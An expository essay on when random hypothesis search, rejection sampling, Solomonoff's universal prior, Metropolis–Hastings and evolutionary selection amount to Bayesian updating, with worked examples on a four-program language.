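# Whether random hypothesis search counts as Bayesian inference, and what bounded agents can learn by it

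## Bayes' rule, search, and the question between them

Bayesian inference is a method for revising the probabilities of hypotheses when new data arrive. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability was published in the 1760s, after his death. Search seems different, because a person, a computer program or a breeding population produces candidates, often at random, tries them, and keeps those that do well. Both can leave a learner with better hypotheses, and some writers describe one as a form of the other. Whether they are right depends on the details of the search and on what they mean by "Bayesian".

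### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Take a hypothesis H, one of several that exclude each other and between them cover every possibility, and some data E. The prior of H is its probability before the data. The likelihood of H is the probability that the data would turn up if H were true. The posterior of H is its probability once the data are in. Bayes' rule ties the three together:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

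The bar means "given". P(E | H) is the likelihood, and P(H | E) is the posterior. P(E) is the sum of each hypothesis's prior times its likelihood, and dividing by it makes the posteriors total 1. Bayesian updating means using this rule to go from priors to posteriors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the rule with American mortality figures. Suppose J. Doe is chosen at random from the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of them died during the year, so the prior probability that Doe died is 2.4/275, or 0.00873. We then learn that Doe was at least 75 years old. About 16.6 million people were, so the probability of this evidence, P(E), is 16.6/275, or 0.06036. Of the 2.4 million who died, 1.36 million were at least 75, so the likelihood is 0.57. The posterior is 0.00873 × 0.57 / 0.06036, or about 0.082. Learning that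 Doe was at least 75 makes the death more than nine times as probable, though still unlikely. The likelihood, which is the share of the dead who were at least 75, is easy to confuse with the posterior, which is the share of people at least 75 who died.

When we compare two hypotheses, P(E) cancels, so the ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their likelihoods. This is convenient for a searcher, because P(E) is a sum over every hypothesis, and a searcher has usually looked at only a few.

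Often the data contradict some hypotheses and follow with certainty from the rest, so every likelihood is 0 or 1. Updating then takes two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. Zeroing sets the probability of each contradicted hypothesis to 0, and rescaling multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The factor is the same for all of them because, if two hypotheses both predicted the data perfectly, the data give no reason to shift confidence between them. Someone who began twice as confident in one as in the other should stay twice as confident.

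None of this determines the priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, by which they roughly mean spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. One proposal for choosing priors comes from the theory of computation.

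### Producing candidates and testing them

Generate-and-test is the simplest kind of search. It produces candidates by some process and keeps those that pass a test. The glossary of *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms*, under "generate and test", gives the example of filling a Sudoku square with random digits and then checking whether the result obeys the rules. The check is quick, but there are 9^81 ways to fill a blank grid, about 2 × 10^77, and random filling ignores everything about Sudoku that would help. Much therefore depends on the proposal distribution, the probabilities with which the procedure produces each candidate. Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of AI research, made this central to their Turing Award lecture, arguing that a system with limited resources shows intelligence to the extent that it arranges for real solutions to come up early.

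Evolutionary search uses a population of candidates in which later ones descend from earlier ones. The procedure scores each candidate, makes more copies of high scorers than of low scorers, and randomly alters some of the copies, either by changing a piece (mutation) or by splicing two parents together (crossover). It then repeats these steps with the new population. A computer program that does this is a genetic algorithm, and a candidate's fitness is the average number of descendants it leaves. In *Bayes &lt; Darwin-Wallace*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, signing as CRS (2009), divides the mechanism into "blind variation", which supplies new types, and "selective retention", which changes how common the existing types are. Under the replicator equation, each type's share of a population changes in proportion to its fitness relative to the average. The equation covers only retention.

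Random program generation applies the same idea to computer programs. Fair coin tosses determine the bits of a program, which then runs on a universal computer, one that can run any program. A particular program of n bits has probability 2^-n, so each extra bit halves its chance. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 considered the probability that a computer running a random program would print a given string. Adding 2^-n over all the programs whose output begins with that string gives the string's universal prior probability. Hutter also describes a generate-and-test procedure due to Leonid Levin that runs all programs side by side. It gives a program of n bits a fraction 2^-n of the computing time, rather than a 2^-n chance of being drawn. It checks what each program prints and discards the program if it fails to solve the problem.

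If every string of bits counts as a program, there are 2^n programs of length n, each with probability 2^-n, so the probabilities for that length alone sum to 1. Each additional length adds another 1, so the total is infinite when it should be at most 1. *Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem* (2018) gives the usual remedy, a prefix-free code.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part III* (2017) defines such a code as one in which no program is the beginning of another. The computer can therefore detect where a program ends without a separate signal, and the probabilities of all programs sum to at most 1.

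### Four programs

A language with only four programs is small enough to work out by hand. Programs A, B, C and D have the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, and no code is the start of another. If we toss a coin, writing 0 for tails and 1 for heads, and stop as soon as the tosses spell a code, we get A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4, and C and D with probability 1/8 each. We use these probabilities as the priors. Now suppose one of the four programs is running, we can't see which, and the first two digits it prints are "01".

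| Program | Code | Prints | Prior | Likelihood of "01" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0000... | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0101... | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| C | 110 | 0111... | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| D | 111 | 01100110... | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The first digit doesn't change the probabilities, because all four programs print 0 first. The second digit rules out A. The products for the other three sum to 1/2, so dividing by 1/2 doubles each of them, and B is still twice as probable as C. The posterior also gives a prediction for the third digit. B would print 0 while C and D would print 1, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the digit is 1, B is ruled out and C and D each have probability 1/2. A fourth digit of 0 would then leave only D.

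Likelihoods need not be 0 or 1. Suppose each digit has one chance in ten of reaching the observer flipped, independently of the others. Program A can now produce a reading of "01", with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, against 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for each of the others. The posteriors come out at 0.1 for A, 0.45 for B, and 0.225 each for C and D. A has lost most of its probability and survives. (The table, without the flips, is the standard version of the example.)

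The priors in the table depend on the choice of codes. If A and C exchange codes, C starts at 1/2 and A at 1/8. After "01" the posteriors are then 4/7 for C, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for D, and a 1 becomes the better bet for the third digit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) raises this objection to the universal prior. On a "natural" machine a row of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, but on a "gruesome" machine the order is reversed. Without a reason to prefer the natural machine, a run of zeros gives no reason to expect another zero. Defenders reply that the predictions of all such priors converge as data accumulate. In the small example this happens quickly, since both sets of codes put everything on D after "0110". Convergence is less help to a learner that has to bet on the third digit than to one with plenty of data.

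### Agents with limits

A table with four rows is easy to fill in, but no computer program can exactly calculate the sum over all programs that defines the universal prior, as Hutter notes. Even a finite calculation may take far too long for the agent that needs the answer. A bounded agent has limited time, memory and data. A computable learner, by contrast, needs only a method that a computer program can carry out, however long it takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* credits the term "bounded rationality" to Herbert Simon, who wanted economists to replace their perfectly rational decision maker with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have.

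Checking one's beliefs for consistency gives an idea of the gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak for someone with 140 logically independent beliefs. There are 2^140 combinations of true and false to consider, about 1.4 × 10^42, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through them. (The encyclopedia describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.)

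Standard probability theory does not allow for this, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent is certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out this problem in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, but suspected that doing so would lead to paradox.

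Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, judge an agent's program rather than its individual decisions. A perfectly rational agent would pick the best action at every instant, but no agent can do this in a non-trivial environment because choosing takes time. For example, a chess program that always finds the right move eventually might take 10^50 times too long. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment, whether or not it calculates probabilities.

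### What "this search is Bayesian" can mean

Calling a search Bayesian can mean that it computes posteriors. Filling in the table is Bayesian in this sense, because it multiplies priors by likelihoods and rescales the results, giving 0, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 after "01". This is a demanding standard for a bounded agent. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which proposes a model of human judgment, starts from the premise that exact posteriors usually require too much computation.

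The claim may instead be about the outputs. If a sealed box takes in "01" and returns the name of one program, and over many runs it returns B half the time, C and D a quarter of the time each, and A never, then its outputs follow the posterior distribution, whatever happens inside. Rejection sampling is designed to produce such outputs. It draws hypotheses from the prior and keeps each with a probability proportional to its likelihood. *The Bayesian Sampler* suggests that the brain draws samples from a posterior without representing probabilities or calculating with them. Anyone who wants the probabilities has to estimate them from the box's outputs, and a few runs can mislead. Two runs will both return B a quarter of the time, even though B's probability is only one half. *Noise in Cognition* traces some systematic errors in human judgment to small samples of this sort.

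The word "Bayesian" is also used much more loosely, for any search whose beliefs respond to evidence in the right direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (Read the Sequences) that any mind which comes to hold true beliefs must have processed some evidence the right way on some occasions, "however inefficiently", and so must have at least a little Bayesian structure. For example, a learner that uses learning by enumeration might list the programs in the order A, B, C, D and always use the first that fits the data. It starts with A and moves to B when it sees "01". It computes no posterior, and it returns B on every run, while the box would return B on half of them. It is still Bayesian in the loose sense, because the data moved it from a program they contradict to one they allow.

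We therefore have to ask separately whether each kind of search is updating in a specific one of these senses. Another question is which patterns no computer program can learn, which ones take too much computation to find, and which truths no reasoner can prove or verify even with unlimited time. Some agents can also search for improvements to their own programs, which raises the question of what rule they would use to accept a change. They could require a proof, run a statistical test, or keep whatever scores higher.

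## When generate-and-test is exact Bayesian updating

Rejection sampling, a form of generate-and-test, returns each hypothesis with exactly its posterior probability, without calculating that probability. The proof takes a few lines.

### Why the survivors follow the posterior

Choose a constant c small enough that c × P(E | H) never exceeds 1. In each round, draw a hypothesis from the prior, independently of earlier rounds, and keep it with probability c × P(E | H). The probability that a round both draws H and keeps it is

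P(H) × c × P(E | H)

Adding this up over all hypotheses gives c × P(E), the probability that a round keeps anything at all. Among the rounds that keep something, the share that keep H is therefore

[P(H) × c × P(E | H)] / [c × P(E)] = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule. The constant cancels, and although P(E) appears in the proof, the searcher never has to know it.

In the language of four programs, 800 draws from the prior should come out roughly like this:

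| Program | Prints | Drawn | Match "01" | Match "011" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0000... | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0101... | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| C | 0111... | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 01100110... | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | 800 | 400 | 200 |

After "01", B, C and D survive in the ratio 2:1:1, which matches their posterior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Half the draws survive, so it takes two draws on average to get each survivor. After "011", only C and D are left, in equal numbers, and each survivor takes four draws on average. The searcher doesn't have to start again when the third digit arrives, because testing the 400 earlier survivors on that digit leaves the same 200. But the stock of candidates shrinks with every digit, and the procedure doesn't replenish it, whereas particle filters do so by copying survivors.

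When the data are noisy, the test has to be random too. In the earlier example with flipped digits, "01" had likelihood 0.09 under A and 0.81 under the others. Keeping candidates with those probabilities takes about 2.2 draws per survivor. Setting c to 1/0.81 keeps every B, C and D and, on average, one A in nine, which reduces the number of draws per survivor to 1.8. Either way, A makes up a tenth of the survivors, which is its posterior probability. A fixed likelihood cutoff gives the wrong proportions. If the searcher keeps only hypotheses with a likelihood above one half, A disappears. If it keeps every hypothesis that could have produced the reading, A still makes up half of the total.

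### Testing by simulation

A searcher can keep a candidate with probability P(E | H) without knowing that probability. It simulates one set of data from the candidate and keeps the candidate only if the simulated data equal the real data. To test A against the noisy reading, for example, we run A, flip each digit with probability one in ten, and see whether the result is "01". The probability of this is nine in a hundred, which is the likelihood of A.

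Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation*, build a general account of reasoning on this loop. Their machine, QUERY, runs two programs that share a supply of random bits. One generates a sample and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, QUERY tries again with fresh bits. In their first example, the generator picks a whole number from 1 to 180 at random, and the test accepts numbers divisible by 2, 3 and 5. The output is equally likely to be 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 or 180, and it takes thirty tries on average. Freer and colleagues intend QUERY as a definition of conditioning on evidence. They don't expect anyone to run it in this form, and they leave faster implementations to other research.

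*Darwin, Galton and the Statistical Enlightenment* (Stigler, 2010) identifies a failed attempt by Francis Galton in 1877 as the first use of rejection sampling to simulate a posterior. *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984) used the same procedure to explain Bayes' theorem. Rubin draws many parameter values from the prior, simulates data from each, and collects the values whose data match the observation. He writes that "this collection of θ values represents the posterior distribution of θ" (quoted in Nott, 2018, *Approximate Bayesian Computation (ABC)*). According to *Approximate Bayesian Computational methods* (Marin, Pudlo and colleagues, 2011), Rubin meant this as an aid to intuition and did not propose it for problems where the likelihood is intractable.

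Population genetics had such problems. In *Inferring coalescence times from DNA sequence data*, Tavaré, Balding and colleagues wanted to estimate how long ago the members of a sample last shared an ancestor. The likelihood of a set of DNA sequences is a sum over every family tree that could connect them. This sum is usually impossible to calculate, but simulating one tree at a time is easy. Marin and colleagues credit this 1997 paper with first proposing rejection by simulation to avoid the calculation.

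Exact matches are rare in practice, and with continuous measurements they have probability zero. In 1999, Pritchard and colleagues therefore compared summaries of the data and accepted any simulation that came within a set tolerance. This method is called approximate Bayesian computation. *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2018) traces the name to Beaumont and colleagues in 2002 and does not apply it to exact matching, which involves no approximation. Marin and colleagues tried the method on an artificial time series of 100 points whose true posterior they could calculate. They simulated a million series and kept the closest 0.1 per cent. The parameter values that produced those series matched the true posterior roughly, but not exactly. A tighter tolerance would have improved the match, but it would have left fewer accepted values or required more computing.

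Suppose the data are "011" and we accept any of the four programs whose output has at most one wrong digit. B prints "010", so this tolerance keeps it, although exact matching would reject it. The survivors are half B, a quarter C and a quarter D. These proportions are the correct posteriors for a different model, in which the reading is equally likely to be any string within one digit of what the program printed. Marin and colleagues attribute the general point to Wilkinson, who argued in 2008 that approximate acceptance amounts to exact inference with an added error term. If the real observations contain that kind of error, the inference is exact, but otherwise the searcher has updated correctly on the wrong likelihood.

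### Random programs as hypotheses

Nothing in the proof limits the number of hypotheses to four. Feeding coin tosses to a universal computer with a prefix-free code draws programs from Solomonoff's prior, which is 2^-l for a program of length l. Run each program and keep it if its output begins with the observed string. A surviving program appears with probability

2^-l / (the sum of 2^-length over all programs that reproduce the data)

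The surviving programs are distributed according to Solomonoff's posterior. Among them, a given 10-bit program appears 1,024 times as often as a given 20-bit program, though the searcher never counts bits or deliberately favors short programs. To predict the next digit, the searcher keeps running the surviving programs and counts how many print 0 and how many print 1. Ullman and Tenenbaum (2020), in *Bayesian Models of Conceptual Development*, describe childhood learning as similar inference over programs that generate possible worlds, although they assume limited resources and much richer building blocks than random bits.

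Some programs, however, never finish. This does no harm if the program keeps printing, as A does, but a search can get stuck on programs that run forever but stop printing before they have produced as many digits as the observer has seen. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually halt, and the same is true of whether it will ever print another digit. If A ran forever without printing anything, a searcher that waited for every candidate would have a one-half chance of waiting forever on its first draw.

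A time limit lets the search continue. It correctly discards the silent version of A, because a program that never prints "01" has likelihood 0. But it also discards slow programs that would have matched. If B needed 1,000 steps to print "01" and the limit were 100, the survivors would be split equally between C and D, as if B had never been in the prior. Raising the limit brings the survivors closer to Solomonoff's posterior, but no algorithm can compute in general how high the limit must be for a given accuracy, because that posterior is uncomputable. Running many candidates in parallel and taking the first match also avoids getting stuck, but it favours fast programs over slow ones, whatever their length.

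A smaller problem for prediction is that a survivor may print the observed string and then nothing more. The shares of survivors predicting 0 and 1 can therefore add up to less than 1, and the searcher has to rescale them.

### Searches that return something else

Small changes to the procedure break its link with the original posterior. Suppose the searcher proposes each of the four programs with probability 1/4 and keeps those that match "01". B, C and D now each make up a third of the survivors, and the predicted chance that the next digit is 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is still a posterior, but for equal priors. So any generate-and-test procedure with a fixed proposal distribution and the right acceptance probabilities is exact Bayesian updating with the proposal distribution as the prior, whether or not anyone holds that prior.

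A searcher with a different prior can correct for the proposals by weighting each survivor by its prior divided by its proposal probability. Here B gets a weight of 1 and C and D get 1/2 each, which restores the posterior of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It can't correct for the absence of a hypothesis that the search never proposes, because there is no survivor to weight.

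Generate-and-test also stops matching Bayesian updating if the searcher chooses among the surviving programs by a rule such as taking the shortest. It then returns B on every run and predicts with certainty that the next digit will be 0, while the posterior gives 0 a probability of 1/2. A searcher that is certain of 0 would bet on it at any odds, and would lose its whole stake if the digit turned out to be 1.

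A searcher may also draw a batch of candidates, score them, and keep the best, which is optimization. If the score is prior times likelihood and the searcher draws ten candidates from the prior after seeing "01", the best scorer is B unless the batch contains no B, which happens with probability (3/4)^10, or about 0.056. The search therefore returns B about 94 per cent of the time, though B's posterior is only 50 per cent. Larger batches push that figure towards 100 per cent, further from the posterior, whereas the accepted candidates in rejection sampling get closer to the posterior with more draws.

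Optimization does better than sampling when the task is to name the program that is running. Always naming B is right half the time, while naming a program drawn from the posterior is right with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16, or 3/8. But the optimizer keeps no record of the other possibilities, and a prediction or a bet on the next digit depends on those.

### Local changes that sample the posterior

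Drawing every candidate from the prior is wasteful. Marin and colleagues point out that these proposals don't use the data, so many land where the posterior is low. People and programs more often start from a hypothesis that already does fairly well and alter it a little. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm turns this kind of search into a way of sampling the posterior. In their history of Bayesian computation, Martin, Frazier and Robert (2022) count Metropolis, his co-authors and Hastings among those who laid the foundations for the computational revolution of the late 20th century.

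Let x be the current hypothesis, and let q(y | x) be the probability that a random change to x proposes y. The algorithm moves to y with probability

min(1, [P(y | E) × q(x | y)] / [P(x | E) × q(y | x)])

If the searcher rejects the proposed hypothesis, it stays at its current hypothesis x and counts x once more. P(E) cancels from the ratio of the two hypotheses' posterior probabilities, so the searcher only needs to compare those two hypotheses.

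To see why this works, imagine a crowd of searchers already spread over the hypotheses in proportion to the posterior. In one step, the fraction of the crowd that moves from x to y is P(x | E) × q(y | x) times the acceptance probability, which comes to

min(P(x | E) × q(y | x), P(y | E) × q(x | y))

Swapping x and y leaves this expression unchanged, so as many searchers move from y to x as from x to y, and the searchers stay distributed in proportion to the posterior. In the long run, a single searcher that can get from any hypothesis to any other will also divide its time among the hypotheses in proportion to the posterior.

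In the earlier noisy reading of "01", the posteriors are 0.1 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.225 each for C and D. Suppose the programs are in a line, in the order D, A, B, C, and a random change proposes a step left or right with equal probability. If the step would go off the end, the algorithm stays where it is. From D, it accepts a step to A with probability 0.1/0.225, or 4/9. From A, it always accepts a step to D or B. If many copies of the algorithm are distributed according to the posterior, the fraction of all copies moving from D to A per step is 0.225 × 1/2 × 4/9 = 0.05, and the fraction moving back is 0.1 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.05.

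Plain hill climbing uses the same random changes but accepts only improvements. Starting from D, it never moves, because D's only neighbour, A, is less probable. It therefore never finds B, which is twice as probable as D. Starting from B or C, it ends at B. Ullman and Tenenbaum picture belief as a landscape whose height at each point shows how probable that model is. A hill climber stops at the first summit it reaches, whereas Metropolis–Hastings keeps moving over the whole landscape and spends time at each point in proportion to its height. To do this, it must sometimes accept a less probable model.

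The q terms matter when the search proposes changes in one direction more often than in the other. Suppose B is twice as probable as C, and the search proposes B from C every time but C from B only half the time. Without the q terms, B would end up four times as common as C. With them, the algorithm accepts every proposed move between the two, and B ends up twice as common as C.

The guarantee also fails if the local changes can't reach every hypothesis. Without noise, A has a posterior of 0 after "01". A searcher that starts at D can leave only through A, so it stays there and reports D with certainty. Larger changes that skip A would fix this. Even a walk that can reach every hypothesis takes time to lose the influence of its starting point. Its successive positions are also correlated, so a thousand steps give the searcher less information than a thousand independent draws would.

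Simulation can replace the likelihood here as well. In a version that Marin and colleagues attribute to Marjoram and colleagues (2003), the searcher moves to a new hypothesis only if data simulated from it fall within the tolerance and it passes an acceptance test based only on priors and proposal probabilities. Marin and colleagues show that this walk samples exactly the same approximate posterior as rejection with that tolerance.

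### How many draws it takes

If candidates come from the prior and the test is an exact match, each draw succeeds with probability P(E), so the average wait for a survivor is 1/P(E) draws. Data with probability 2^-30 need 1,073,741,824 draws on average, and after that many draws there is still a 37 per cent chance of having no survivor. One survivor is only a single sample from the posterior. Estimating a posterior probability near one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes about a hundred survivors, and so about a hundred billion draws.

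The average number of draws needed per survivor doubles each time the probability of the data halves. At a million draws per second, each survivor takes about 18 minutes when the data have probability 2^-30, nearly 13 days at 2^-40, and about 36,000 years at 2^-60.

When the hypotheses are random programs, the number of draws needed depends on how regular the data are. If some program of l bits reproduces the data, a random program does so with probability at least 2^-l, so the search needs at most 2^l draws on average. For a million digits printed by a 30-bit program, that is at most about a billion draws, not counting the time needed to run each program. If the digits have no pattern, any program that prints them must be about as long as the digits themselves, which makes the search infeasible.

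Importance sampling can draw hypotheses from a proposal distribution other than the prior, and the number of draws it needs depends on how far the proposal distribution is from the posterior. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under the posterior, of log(posterior probability / proposal probability). *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that about e^KL draws are both necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, provided that the log ratio doesn't vary much around its average. With substantially fewer draws, the sample is likely to miss the hypotheses that hold most of the posterior probability.

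When every likelihood is 0 or 1 and the proposals come from the prior, the posterior of each survivor is its prior divided by P(E). So e^KL is exactly 1/P(E), and weighting saves nothing over rejection: the billion draws remain a billion. Other proposals can do better. For the four programs after "01", e^KL is 2 with the prior as the proposal distribution and about 1.4 with equal chances, because the prior spends half its draws on A and equal chances spend only a quarter. (With numbers this small the formula is only a comparison of efficiency, since the theorem is about large samples.)

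A larger case shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose we want to know about 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, but can sample only from a fair coin. The formula of Chatterjee and Diaconis puts the number of samples needed at 10^16, give or take a few powers of ten. The traditional calculation, based on the variance of the estimate, gives about 3 × 10^21. Rejection sampling would need about 3 × 10^25 draws for each survivor, because its constant must be low enough to allow for the most extreme result, 100 heads.

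The kind of accuracy wanted determines which figure applies to importance sampling. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that the worst-case bias and mean squared error are small when the sample is much bigger than the larger, variance-based figure, which corresponds to the chi-square divergence. Keeping the mean squared error small takes more draws than being close to the right answer most of the time, because rare samples with enormous weights contribute heavily to squared error. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem is more precise than the e^KL threshold in their abstract. The theorem's bounds contain an extra term for how often the logarithm of the weight is far from its average. If this happens often, the number of draws known to be enough can be far above the number known to be necessary.

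Both measures favour proposals closer to the posterior, and a proposal distribution identical to the posterior would waste no draws. But finding such a distribution is most of the work of learning. Metropolis–Hastings partly does this by starting each proposal from a hypothesis that has already done well, which helps if the neighbours of good hypotheses tend to be good too. If one program in 2^30 fits the data and the rest all fail equally badly, the failures don't show which local changes would help, and the search still takes about a billion tries.

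## Natural selection and Bayes' rule: the shared equation and its limits

Unlike rejection sampling, a breeding population replaces the members it loses by copying the survivors. When the number of copies is proportional to fitness, each type's share of the population changes by the same formula as a Bayesian's probability for each hypothesis.

### One formula with two sets of names

If type i has share x_i and fitness f_i, and the average fitness of the population is F, the replicator equation gives the type's share in the next generation as

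new x_i = x_i × f_i / F

Bayes' rule, with its factors in the same order, is

P(H_i | E) = P(H_i) × P(E | H_i) / P(E)

Two people noticed the match independently: Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*. The terms pair off like this:

| Bayes' rule | Replicator equation |
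|---|---|
| Prior of a hypothesis | Share of a type before selection |
| Likelihood | Fitness |
| P(E) | Average fitness |
| Posterior | Share after selection |

P(E) corresponds to average fitness because it is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors. On his blog, writing as CRS, Shalizi recalls getting the idea in 2003 at a seminar on combining models by giving each a weight that falls exponentially with its errors. It occurred to him that a very large genetic algorithm without mutation or crossover would weight models this way, and the next day he saw that Bayes' rule does too.

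The four programs can be run as a population of 800 copies, divided in proportion to the priors as before. The reading "01" gives A fitness 0 and the others fitness 1, so the average fitness is 1/2. The new shares are 0 for A, 1/2 for B, and 1/4 each for C and D, which are the posteriors. If every survivor leaves two offspring instead of one, the population returns to 800, and the shares are the same because the factor of two cancels. Selection on the next digit starts from these shares, as a posterior serves as the prior for the next piece of data.

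A stays at 0, and a type absent at the start never appears. *Conjugate Natural Selection* (Raab, de Alfaro and Liu, 2022) proves the corresponding result for the continuous-time version of the equation.

### Fitness that depends on the rest of the population

A hypothesis's likelihood depends only on that hypothesis and the data, but a type's fitness may also depend on how common the other types are. Suppose types B, C and D have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each eats a different food, so members of a common type have less to eat. Let each type's fitness be 1 minus its share. B then has fitness 1/2, C and D have 3/4, and the average is 5/8. The next generation's shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and over later generations they approach a third each. A Bayesian who updated this way would be lowering B's probability merely because it was high, without any new data.

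Harper and Shalizi both treat Bayes' rule as the special case of the replicator equation in which fitness doesn't depend on the population.

Some of the mathematics of inference still applies in the wider case. The state with equal thirds is evolutionarily stable, meaning that selection returns a population to it after a small disturbance. Harper proves that near such a state, if all fitnesses are positive, the KL divergence between the stable shares and the current ones falls in every generation. In the example, it falls from 0.057 to 0.009 in the first generation. Harper compares the stable state to the true distribution a learner is trying to find, but in this example the stable state is a balance that the competitors reach without having to predict anything.

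### Mutation and a truth that can change

Bayes' rule has no step for mutation. Suppose the population breeds after "01", and each offspring has a 10 per cent chance of turning into one of the other three types at random. Selection gives A, B, C and D shares of 0, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Mutation then turns one in thirty of the other types' offspring into A, which brings A back after the data had refuted it. The shares become 0.033 for A, 0.467 for B, and 0.25 each for C and D.

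The difference can grow with more data. A third digit of 1 rules out A and B, but another round of mutation gives them shares of 0.033 each and leaves C and D with 0.467 each. If the fourth digit is 0, A and D survive, with shares of 0.067 and 0.933. Bayesian updating would assign all the probability to D.

The population's shares are the right answer to a different problem, in which the running program can change. After each generation there is a one in ten chance that another program, chosen at random, takes over and continues from the same position in its own output. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random with fixed probabilities and affects what the observer sees. The shares of 0.033, 0.467, 0.25 and 0.25 are then exactly the probabilities that each program will print the next digit. A should regain a share, because it may have taken over since the second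 digit.

*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that, in general, the replicator equation with mutation added is the prediction step of a hidden Markov model. Counting the population after selection but before mutation instead gives the probability of each state at the time of the latest observation.

Akyıldız concludes that evolution works more like tracking than learning, where "learning" means fitting the parameters of a model. Mutation gradually erases the effects of past selection. In the example, each round of mutation closes 13 per cent of the gap between a type's share and one quarter, so without further selection B would fall from 0.5 to about 0.264 in twenty generations. In many practical hidden Markov models, the influence of the past likewise fades exponentially fast, so only recent environments matter much. Mutation rates may also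 evolve, but Akyıldız would still call that tracking.

Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, cites the same result as a reason to give up the Bayesian analogy, since the equation with mutation is no longer a Bayesian update. That is right if the program never changes, but if it does change, the calculation is Bayesian as long as the mutation rates match the rates at which the program changes. Nothing in the equation makes them match. If the program switched once in a hundred generations while a tenth of the offspring mutated, the shares would be wrong again.

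Later mathematics extends the match to continuous time and continuously varying traits, where fitness is a growth rate and corresponds to the logarithm of the likelihood. Pathiraja and Wacker (2024), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, prove that the replicator equation with mutation approaches the standard equation for tracking a hidden signal from noisy observations, as smooth approximations to those observations become finer. They also try fitness functions that assign higher fitness to traits close to the population average, or to traits far from it.

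These functions help when the tracker's model is wrong. Pathiraja and Wacker study a linear system with Gaussian noise and an unknown bias in the signal's motion. Their fitness function has two adjustable weights, one for fitting the data and one for conformity. Many pairs of weights minimize the long-run squared error, but only one also makes the spread of the population equal to that error, so the tracker is neither overconfident nor underconfident. In one dimension, where they work out the formula, this pair usually makes fitness depend on the population. A population-dependent rule can therefore do better than exact updating on a wrong model, although they leave nonlinear systems to future work.

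### Mutations as experiments

Iacovacci proposes replacing the Bayesian analogy with a causal one. In his analogy, a mutant offspring is like a treated patient and its parent is like an untreated control, so the difference in their fitness is the effect of the mutation. He proves that the change in a population's average fitness is the sum of a selection term and a term for the average effect of mutations.

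In the four-program example, average fitness on the "01" test starts at 0.5. Selection adds 0.5, and mutation subtracts 0.033 because one offspring in thirty turns into A and fails the test, so the new average is 0.967. Splitting the change into these two parts is a case of the Price equation, an accounting identity that holds whatever the causes are, as Iacovacci acknowledges. Interpreting the parts as the causal effects of selection and mutation requires further assumptions. Iacovacci limits this interpretation to asexual populations in an unchanging environment, and its simplest form requires mutations to arise independently of their effects on fitness.

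Vasylenko and Livnat (2026), in *An abstract model of nonrandom, non-Lamarckian mutation in evolution*, dispute that independence. They cite measurements of the mutation that causes sickle-cell anaemia and protects against malaria. It arises anew more often in sub-Saharan Africans than in northern Europeans, and more often in the gene where it protects than in a related gene where it doesn't. A second study found a similar pattern for a mutation that protects against sleeping sickness. They propose that information accumulates in the genome over generations and influences which mutations occur, without the organism sensing what it needs, but two mutations are limited evidence for a general theory of evolution.

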